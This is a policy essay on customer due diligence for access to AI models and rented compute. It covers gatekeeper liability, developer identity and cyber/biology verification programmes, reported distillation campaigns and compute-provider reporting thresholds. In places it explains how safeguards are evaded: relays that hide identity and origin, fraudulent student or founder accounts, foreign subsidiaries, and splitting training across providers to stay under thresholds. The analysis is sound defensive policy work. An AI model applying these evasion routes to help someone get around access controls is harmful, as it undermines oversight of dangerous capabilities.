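Kraakman, as summarised by Zittrain, distinguished several roles for people in a position to prevent wrongdoing. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can judge and influence the client's conduct. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. In customer due diligence, a know-your-customer check is a bouncer's job, account monitoring is closer to a chaperone's, and reporting a suspicious customer is a whistleblower's. A firm may be able to fill one of these roles but not the others.

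Refusing a customer doesn't always stop the misuse. Rosenzweig considers content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages in many places so that they load faster. If the network drops a malicious site, readers can still reach it, only more slowly. It also matters whether an intermediary can cut off one user without cutting off others. When an app's users share one account, the firm upstream may have to either tolerate a user who broke the rules or cut off everyone.

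A firm that could stop a harmful customer may keep serving it for the money. Tuch points out that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they must monitor, and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Liability gives them a reason to refuse bad customers. In a hypothetical example from Spier and Van Loo, a platform hosts a bad actor whose content is worth 15 to users and earns the platform 10, but does 40 of harm to other people. If the platform must pay for the whole harm, it removes the content, which is the right outcome because the harm exceeds the total benefit of 25. But if liability is too heavy, gatekeepers will refuse good customers as well.

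Suppose the platform instead earns 30 from the same content. The total benefit is then 45, which is more than the harm of 40, but a platform that had to pay damages of 40 would still remove the content. Spier and Van Loo propose setting damages at the harm minus the benefit to users, which is 25. The platform would then remove the content when it earns 10 and keep it when it earns 30.

The example helps explain why heavy penalties can cause de-risking. A company counts what a risky group of customers pays but not what those customers gain beyond the price, so it may refuse the whole group.

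However, the formula requires an estimate of the harm, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm from an AI-assisted biological attack. No company could pay for a pandemic either, and once the possible damages exceed everything a firm owns, raising them further doesn't deter it any more. A duty to carry out a specified check avoids this difficulty, because a regulator can fine a firm for skipping the check before anyone is harmed.

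A due diligence duty is closer to negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, than to strict liability, under which it pays regardless. Spier and Van Loo expect negligence to cause less overblocking. But courts must then work out what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when the technology changes quickly. A detailed list of required checks makes this easier but may go out of date.

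Emphasizing liability can also make firms less willing to search for fraud. Cunningham makes this argument about firms that vet companies seeking investors' money, and recommends adding rewards. Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed a remedy modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, in which gatekeepers that report their suspicions to a regulator would gain immunity from later legal action. Tuch supports the proposal but thinks the immunity is difficult to get right. Broad immunity gives a firm less reason to keep checking after it files a report, while under narrow immunity, filing could even increase the firm's liability by showing that it had noticed warning signs.

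### How easily customers can go round it

The effect of a check depends on what other routes are open, and a simple calculation shows how. The figures in this and later calculations are invented.

Suppose a barred user can reach the same model in three ways, each with a difficulty score that counts money, time and the risk of getting caught. Opening an account with the developer under a false name scores 100, going through a careless reseller scores 60, and going through an unauthorised relay scores 30. The user picks the relay. If the developer then tightens its checks until a false account scores 300, the user can still use the relay at 30. Access is only as difficult as the easiest route, so making any other route more difficult doesn't make access harder.

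Action against the relay does more, but only until the reseller becomes the cheaper option. If the authorities triple the relay's cost to 90, the user switches to the reseller and pays 60. To raise the price of access to 100, the authorities would have to raise the cost of both the relay and the reseller to at least 100. Stricter checks by the developer would start to matter only beyond that point.

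This is a reason to look at the least protected route before adding a second or third check to the best protected one. Checks by the developer can still be useful while relays exist, because the calculation assumes that users know every route and can use each at the stated cost. Someone who has never heard of relays, or who worries that one would steal their data, might give up when the developer refuses them, though a well-funded company that wants millions of answers probably wouldn't. Some displacement is likely, as when offshore money moved into British property, but the calculation cannot show how much.

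Routes also differ in what they provide. Suppose the best model is worth 200 to a user, while an open-weight model is worth 90 and costs 10 to run. The open-weight model leaves the user 80 better off, so they will choose the best model only while access to it costs less than 120. Above that price they switch, and further screening has no effect on them. Screening has still left them with a weaker tool. How much that achieves depends on the gap between the two models, which shrinks when a better open-weight model comes out.

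Some routes have no gatekeeper. Zittrain described how the newest file-sharing programs of the early 2000s often did without the central websites and services that courts could shut down, and he expected regulators to turn to the software's developers. An open-weight model running on its user's own hardware poses much the same problem. Moving to a country with weaker rules is another way to avoid screening, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme for supervising compute providers depends on many countries adopting it.

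### When two firms check the same customer

A barred user needs only one of the three routes above. But a request that passes through two firms in a row has to get past both, so a second check can reduce the number of bad customers who succeed.

Suppose two firms screen customers in turn, and each misses 20 of every 100 bad customers. If the checks are independent, the second firm misses a fifth of the 20 who got past the first, so 4 reach the model. More will reach it if bad customers who pass the first check are more likely than other bad customers to pass the second.

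Often they are likelier. If both firms ask for a scan of a passport and examine it with similar software, a forgery that satisfied the first will probably satisfy the second, and perhaps 18 of the 20 get through. If the checks are identical, all 20 do. In general, the share that gets past both firms is the share that passes the first, multiplied by the share of those customers that then passes the second:

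P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A second check adds most when it uses a different kind of signal from the first. For example, a firm that monitors behaviour may catch a customer who passed another firm's identity check with a forged passport. But both checks can fail for the same reason. According to CNAS, unauthorised relays can replace the user's identity, disguise where the traffic comes from and mix it with other customers' requests, which defeats checks on identity, origin and behaviour at once.

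Extra checks also wrongly reject more honest customers. If two independent checks each reject 1% of them, together they reject almost 2%.

### What the check costs

When dangerous customers are rare, a check that wrongly flags only 1% of good customers can still produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to people planning serious harm. A check that catches 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would flag 180 bad accounts and 9,998 good ones.

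| | Bad accounts | Good accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 9,998 | 10,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,802 | 989,822 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are dangerous. If the firm closes all the flagged accounts, it shuts out about 56 honest customers for every dangerous one. If its staff instead spend an hour investigating each account, that takes more than 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. A large developer could easily afford those staff but a small app builder could not, although the app builder would also have fewer accounts to check.

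The firm could instead check only the accounts that could do the most damage. Suppose 10,000 customers want either help with sensitive biology or unusually high volumes, and half of the 200 bad accounts are among them. The same check then flags 90 bad accounts and 99 good ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts are bad. But the firm no longer checks the other 100 bad accounts.

It could also put every flagged account through a second, independent check of the same quality and close only those that fail both. It would then close 162 bad accounts and about 100 good ones, but miss 38 bad accounts instead of 20. The two firms in the passport example used the opposite rule, under which either could refuse a customer. That rule catches more bad customers but also turns away more good ones. A law that requires two checks should therefore specify what happens when they disagree.

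False alarms are less of a problem when there are many bad accounts. CNAS reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If a service with a million accounts had 20,000 fraudulent ones, the same check would catch 18,000 of them and wrongly flag 9,800 others, so almost two in three alarms would be real. A firm could therefore justify closing accounts automatically to stop mass distillation and still need a person to review each alarm about a biological weapon.

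Opponents also fear that new duties will slow innovation. The evidence on product liability that Spier and Van Loo review is mixed. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers' research spending rose with liability risk when the risk was low or moderate and fell when it was high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer new medical-device patents, which suggests that more liability may encourage some inventions. Neither study looked at customer checks. The findings are a reason to doubt that any duty must slow innovation, but they provide little evidence of how large a duty a small AI company could bear.

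### Several gatekeepers or one

If several firms have a duty to check, each may assume that another is doing it. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch 2010) observes that most earlier theory assumed either a single gatekeeper or several who could each stop a fraud alone. In practice, the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal depend on one another, and wrongdoing can go undetected in areas that none of them covers. CNAS sees a similar danger in AI, where complicated contracts between developers and cloud companies can make it unclear who is responsible for stopping a distillation campaign.

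When several firms screen the same customers, each has more reason to rely on the others if the law penalizes it only when harm occurs. Suppose a firm believes that the next firm in the chain catches 80 of every 100 bad customers. Its own check can then stop at most 20 more, so it has a reason to spend less on checking. If the next firm reasons the same way, both overestimate the other's checks and many bad customers get through. The temptation is much weaker if each firm must do a specified check and pays a penalty for skipping it, regardless of what other firms do. FinCEN's real-estate rule dealt with the problem differently, by making one firm responsible for each report.

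Even when duties are clear, each firm may see only part of the evidence. Tuch (2017) therefore suggests encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to pool their information, since otherwise none of them may become suspicious enough to file a report.

Giving the whole duty to one firm makes it clear who is responsible and avoids duplicate checks, but nobody else will catch the bad customers that firm misses. The firm would also have to see the traffic on every route, and no firm does. CNAS concludes that no company or government agency has enough visibility, authority or incentive to stop adversarial distillation alone. This conclusion suits CNAS's case for coordinated government action, but AWS keeps prompts from the developers whose models it hosts, which supports the part about visibility.

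A single gatekeeper also has power over people who have done nothing wrong. Regulators increasingly require large firms to inspect and discipline the businesses they deal with. Van Loo (2020) warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that a badly designed system would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The gatekeeper may also have a stake in the decision. A developer that screens for distillation has to decide whether a customer is stealing from it or merely competing with it.

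It is hard to reduce this power without making the gatekeeper easier to evade. Rosenzweig notes that there are so many web hosts that a customer wrongly rejected by one can find another. Malicious customers who are rejected can also switch to another host.

Spreading the duty over many firms doesn't limit anyone's power if they all make the same decision. If every AI company used the same blacklist, a person wrongly on it would lose access everywhere. If they all bought identity checks from one supplier, a forgery that fooled the supplier would get past every company. Firms that rely on different evidence are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, but an honest customer may have to satisfy several of them. A customer who is refused needs to know which firm made the decision and how to challenge it.

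## Model developers

A developer that sells access to its own model does well on most of the five tests, at least with customers who buy from it directly. On its own API, it has what CNAS calls "near-total visibility" of prompts, identity, network origin and behaviour. That visibility extends only to the account holder, who may be an app builder with many users of its own.

Because a developer controls the model, it can also block one kind of request, or send it to a weaker model, without refusing the customer the rest of the service. In August 2026, Anthropic still routed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

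A model developer's incentives to screen depend on the purpose of the screening. The developer already has a commercial reason to stop distillation, but enforcing a country ban reduces its sales, and an attack planned with its model mostly hurts other people.

Due diligence by developers is weakest against evasion, because someone whom Anthropic refuses can look for Claude on a cloud platform, through a router or from an unauthorised relay. The cost of checking is manageable for a company with millions of customers, but the checks also take honest customers' time, reduce their privacy and sometimes deny them access.

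### Identity and business checks

Anthropic and OpenAI ask only some customers for documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a customer may be asked when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic does not list the capabilities there or explain what makes an account look suspicious. This keeps useful information from people trying to evade the checks, but it also prevents honest customers from predicting when they will be asked.

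An individual must show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images.

OpenAI may require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use some products or models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business gives its official name and address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, company documents and evidence that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may check these against official records and ask what the organisation does or how it plans to use the service. A person may verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one operator to open hundreds of accounts. OpenAI also occasionally asks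 other users for identity documents to confirm that they are eligible, and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

These checks cover the first two steps of customer due diligence and a small part of the risk rating. Neither company lists the beneficial owner among its published requirements. A registration number can lead to ownership records, but only in countries whose company registers publish them. OpenAI mentions "compliance or risk screening", which might include ownership, but gives no details.

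### Restrictions by country and by owner

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports API access, and may block accounts that use the API, or offer it to others, from anywhere else. Location-based rules are simple to state, but a company can evade them fairly easily by sending its traffic through another country or opening a subsidiary there.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tried to stop companies in countries where it does not sell, such as China, from gaining access through foreign subsidiaries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of such a country, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share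 data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary would find it hard to resist such demands.

Anthropic was the first American AI company to restrict sales in this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Given that loss, Anthropic presumably means to enforce the rule against customers it can identify, but identifying them is harder.

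Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of an app builder in London. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the app builder, which is below the limit. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the app builder, so the app builder still falls under the broader part of the rule, which covers control. Anthropic would need shareholder records from two countries to find this out, because the app builder's name, address and registration number would all be genuinely British and wouldn't reveal who controls it.

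### Verified access to cyber and biology capabilities

Developers ask for much more evidence when a customer wants help with work that could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that attackers and defenders need the same cyber skills, so the company blocks most cyber work on its generally available models and relaxes the block for customers it has vetted. Since October 2026 its verification programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

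| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

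An applicant for Defense Access verifies its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts. Red Team Access requires proof of professional standing. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

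The programme also restricts nested customers' access. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to serve clients has to register each service separately, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. It has in effect avoided having to check nested customers by denying them direct access.

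OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity process includes a government document and a KYC check. The key is a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied off it, so a thief who learns the password still can't sign in. For GPT-6 Cyber, an approved organisation must also send its requests from a network address that OpenAI has listed. These measures make it harder for a verified customer to lose its login details or lend them to someone else, neither of which a name check alone would reveal.

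In biology, developers have mostly granted restricted access to institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe research that fits the institution's mission. The institution must appoint someone to oversee access and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI offers its most capable life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, only to eligible institutions in a limited release, according to its *Request access*. Anthropic moved more slowly, and in August 2026 it still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it built an access programme with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

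### The accounts that Anthropic caught in February 2026

The best public evidence on how well a developer can screen its own customers comes from three distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns involved 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies gained access through relays, and the campaigns differed greatly in size.

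| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Main evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata matched senior staff's public profiles |
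| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic compared request metadata (information about a request other than its text) and IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. Outsiders can't test them because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, but several kinds of evidence supported the same conclusions.

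DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, which Anthropic took as an attempt to spread the load and avoid detection. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model to reason. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to see that they were connected, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

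Anthropic has not explained which checks the 24,000 accounts had passed, but it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the most commonly exploited ways of setting up fraudulent accounts. Some applicants had evidently made false claims to be students, researchers or founders, and Anthropic had accepted too many of those claims.

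Stricter checks on each account would have helped, but they could not have been enough. The three campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account, a total that a busy programmer could reach alone. Some accounts must have sent far more than others, and Anthropic does not say over what period the exchanges took place. Still, most of the accounts may have had nothing unusual about them except a false or borrowed identity.

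The evidence was what the accounts had in common. Suppose that one honest account in 1,000 sends a prompt using a particular template in a given hour. Among 300 unrelated accounts, usually none would send one in that hour. If 200 send one in the same hour, and several pay with the same card, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation, even if all 300 account holders have shown genuine passports. An identity check covers one customer at a time, so it can't reveal that hundreds of customers are working for the same company.

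Some analysts had expected this weakness. When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025) that it checked organisations rather than individual users, and that addressing the threats also required profiling users.

Comparing accounts only finds those that resemble one another, so it would miss a campaign whose operators varied their prompts, payments and timing more carefully. Anthropic does not report how many legitimate accounts it closed by mistake or how many campaigns it missed.

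The total of 16 million exchanges also doesn't show how much each company gained. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It argues that even a share of these would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated DeepSeek had used to fine-tune its R1 model. That is true of MiniMax's and Moonshot's shares, but DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. At the same average length, its share would be 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than it used to fine-tune R1.

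### What the law requires

Developers have adopted most of these checks through their own policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and publish a report with each new model, including any general restrictions on its use. None of these duties requires developers to identify their customers.

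New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't require them to identify customers either. Illinois has also adopted a statute on frontier developers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites any state's statute when explaining its identity checks, although Anthropic refers to unspecified "legal obligations".

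The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring customer checks. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice on how to do so gives limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore choose to check its customers. It could instead rely on filtering or on changing the model's behaviour, if that reduced the risk enough.

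American sanctions law forbids US companies to deal with people and companies whom the Treasury has blocked, and a company can be liable even if it didn't know who its customer was. The law doesn't prescribe any particular check, but a developer that never asks for customers' names risks liability for serving someone who is blocked.

The brief export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 went much further. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

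A permanent rule of this kind would affect Americans as much as foreigners, because the only way to rule out foreign users is to check every user's citizenship. A billing address doesn't prove citizenship, and neither does an ordinary driving licence, which many non-citizens hold. The legal basis for such orders was also unsettled. Ten days before this order, CNAS had written that the Commerce Department's export-control office did not treat access to a model through an API as a controlled item.

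### The case for making developers responsible

The argument for placing the main duty on developers is that only a handful of companies make the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect each company closely. Developers also test a model before release and usually learn before anyone else that it can, for example, find software flaws better than most professionals. They can therefore decide which capabilities need a customer check before the model has any customers, while a reseller would have to wait for the developer to tell it what the model can do.

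A developer that reads requests can also consider them alongside the customer's behavior. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which drew on reporting by *The New York Times*. The users had evaded Anthropic's country restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they meant to make a weapon, and the same biology could have been used to develop a vaccine. Their attempts at concealment were the deciding factor, and a firm that checked only passports or only prompts might have missed them.

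The obvious difficulty is that a developer sees only its own service. Sharing signals between firms could help with this.

Anthropic has partly solved this problem for its cyber programme. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft or AWS's Claude Platform can link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply there, so Anthropic checks customers whom another company bills. Customers on one Google service must also agree to share data with Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme depends on a new system for storing customers' data that Anthropic has not yet made generally available. A developer can evidently make its own check a condition of access on other companies' platforms, at least for capabilities that customers want badly enough, but this does not address ordinary use on those platforms.

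### Rivals and researchers

A legal duty to screen would also let developers present refusals that benefit them commercially as compliance. Anthropic justified its ownership rule mainly on national security grounds, but also warned that Chinese-controlled firms could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Both reasons may be sincere, but a regulator would struggle to tell which one had led to a particular company losing access.

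Researchers face a different problem, because the programmes rely heavily on institutions. An independent security researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled she is. OpenAI's biology programme takes organisations, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements. In its description of the latter, OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program leaves out people who study models independently of any university or company, some of whom look for faults that the developer would prefer not to publicise.

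Customers have little recourse when a developer refuses or withdraws access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw cyber access at its "sole discretion". OpenAI does not let staff override a failed verification or explain the decision further, though some customers can retry or appeal. It also mistakenly removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

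A statute could reduce this power by requiring published criteria, a reason for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic's evidence list for testing firms shows that criteria can be quite specific. But a detailed reason also helps a fraudster prepare a better application. A developer could still tell applicants that a document was unreadable or a registration number was wrong, and withhold only its methods for detecting coordinated accounts. An outside reviewer could see those methods in confidence.

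### Privacy and missing documents

Identity checks also make conversations with a model less private. When Anthropic introduced them, some users worried about how it would store and use their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* pointed out that Illinois law treats facial data as biometric information, and that people could until now use chatbots under a pseudonym. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and crimes committed against them, often because they don't want to ask anyone who knows their name.

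Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, that Anthropic doesn't train models on them, and that its contracts limit what Persona may do with them. This lowers the risk of misuse inside Anthropic. But Anthropic can still open the records when it needs to, for example in an appeal, and will disclose data in response to valid legal demands. A court could therefore connect a verified name to an account and to any conversations Anthropic has kept from it.

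Others can't pass the check at all. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse expired documents, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries and territories on its list. A refugee whose only document is an expired passport would fail both companies' checks. People with valid documents can also be rejected. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer reported being rejected on the first attempt, although the process had appeared to succeed and the account details matched the identity document. Another user suggested that the developer's region might be the cause. One post can't show how common such rejections are, and neither company publishes a rate.

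The strongest reply to both objections is to check only customers who want dangerous capabilities, an approach OpenAI describes as "safeguards that rise with capability". Most people would never have to show a document, and anyone who failed the check would keep the ordinary service, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's rejected applicants do now. The burden would fall on fewer people, but it could be heavy for them. A biologist who can't use the best model for professional work loses most of that model's value, and a developer that sets its filters too broadly will make many harmless customers go through verification.

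This reply works for misuse but much less well for distillation. The three campaigns mostly sought Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use, which ordinary customers also pay for. A developer could instead ask for documents above a certain volume of use, but the 24,000 accounts averaged 690 exchanges each, so a threshold of 10,000 exchanges would have missed most of them.

A better trigger for identity checks would be membership in a suspicious group of accounts. A developer that finds several hundred accounts sending the same prompts at the same times could suspend them all until each holder completes a check. Honest customers in the group could clear themselves in minutes if they had the documents, and customers outside it could remain pseudonymous. Under OpenAI's limit of one verification per person, the operator of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 different people or convincing forgeries.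 An operator who can buy or rent identities would still get some accounts through, but replacing a banned account would cost much more than creating another email address.

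## Cloud companies that rent out computing power

A company that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve can train its own model or download and run an open-weight one. Both require chips, which the company can rent from a compute provider if it cannot buy enough. A compute provider can see how heavily customers use its machines but normally knows little about what they use them for, whereas a model developer can read its customers' requests.

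### What a compute provider can see

To bill customers, a provider has to know who they are, how they pay, which chips they rent and for how many hours. The provider also runs the building and its network, so it can measure how much electricity the chips draw, how busy they are and how much data they exchange. Heim and colleagues argue that this information, most of which providers already have, is enough to estimate a job's type and how much computing it has used. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, and the chips exchange data at regular intervals. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls during the day, and small groups of chips answer separate requests.

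Contracts and encryption normally prevent the provider's staff from seeing the customer's work. The provider might know that a customer spent two months training something on 20,000 chips without knowing whether it was a chatbot or a weather forecasting model. It would know even less about what the finished model can do. A customer can also disguise training as ordinary use by running pointless calculations, although it has to pay for the extra computing time.

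A cloud provider that knows little about its customer can still switch off rented chips within minutes, which an exporter can't do once it has shipped the same chips to a warehouse abroad.

### KYC for computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to identify customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report those who pose a high risk. Although the scheme is called Know-Your-Customer (KYC), it goes beyond a KYC check and includes much of customer due diligence. Egan and Heim argue that it could be more precise than export controls on chips, because a provider can let a customer use a limited amount of computing power and suspend access later.

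Egan and Heim wanted the government to design the threshold with industry and change it over time, so that ordinary customers would stay below it. They also thought the scheme would need other countries to adopt similar rules.

A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers:

- A **securer** protects the customer's model from theft, for example by hackers who want to copy its parameters.
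- A **record keeper** notes who uses large amounts of computing power and passes this to the government when the law requires it.
- A **verifier** checks what customers say about their work. If a developer told a regulator that it had used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model, the provider could compare that figure with its own measurements.
- An **enforcer** limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

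Providers can keep records with little more than their billing systems. Verification is harder because it depends on measurements that a customer can distort, and it becomes much more intrusive if a regulator wants to know anything about the model beyond its size. Enforcement is technically easy, but a provider that acts on its own suspicion could destroy months of a customer's work by mistake. Heim and colleagues envisage the provider as an intermediary for public rules, which suggests that a regulator should usually decide when to enforce them.

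### How a reporting threshold works

American proposals have often used a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's law on frontier developers. A provider can estimate whether a customer has reached it from four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

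Suppose a customer rents 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

35,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.09 × 10^26

The customer has just crossed the threshold, and the provider must report it. But if the customer had written less efficient software and reached only 30% utilisation, the total would have been 8.2 × 10^25 and the provider would have had nothing to report. The provider can't know the utilisation when it signs the contract, so it would have to guess or keep measuring it.

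Now suppose the customer rents half the chips from each of two providers.

| Order | At 30% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 chips from one provider | 8.2 × 10^25 | 1.09 × 10^26 | 1.36 × 10^26 |
| 17,500 chips from each of two providers | 4.1 × 10^25 each | 5.4 × 10^25 each | 6.8 × 10^25 each |

Neither provider reports anything, even at 50%. Training one model at two sites at once is awkward because they must keep exchanging data over long distances. The customer can avoid this by renting all 35,000 chips from one provider for 45 days, saving the half-trained model and finishing it on another provider's chips. Each provider would again see about 5.4 × 10^25 operations.

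A regulator could make splitting harder by assuming that every chip runs at full speed. Each half of the order would then count as 1.36 × 10^26 operations, and the customer would need a third provider to stay under 10^26. But this rule would also cover anyone who rented about 13,000 chips for 90 days, even if those chips performed far fewer than 10^26 operations.

It could instead require providers to report every customer that uses at least 10^25 operations, and add up each customer's total itself. A customer would then have to split its computing among eleven providers to avoid being reported. This works only if the reports identify beneficial owners, because otherwise two subsidiaries of the same company would look like unrelated customers.

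The threshold also goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train, an equally good one would take an eighth as many two years later.

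### American rules and proposals from 2021 to early 2026

The first American attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers was aimed at foreign hackers and had little to do with AI. The government was worried about hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

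President Biden's executive order on AI extended the plan in October 2023. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their own customers.

The Commerce Department combined these duties in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required each cloud company to run a customer identification programme that collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. The company would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, including anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. It would have had to certify its programme to the department every year and report a covered training run within 15 days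 of learning about it.

The duties for resellers were meant to deal with nested customers. An American cloud company could have supplied a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme. The American company would have had to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request, and to drop a reseller that failed to correct serious faults. It would have relied on the reseller's checks but remained responsible for choosing a reseller that made them.

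This is a reasonable way to reach customers the cloud company never meets, but a written programme doesn't show whether the reseller follows it. *Global Shell Games* found that many company-formation firms ignored the international standard. The proposal also required identification for rentals of any size. A company renting out cheap web servers would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign, so Americans would have had to identify themselves too.

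The department did not finish the rule before Biden left office. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, and with it the instructions on AI training and resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place.

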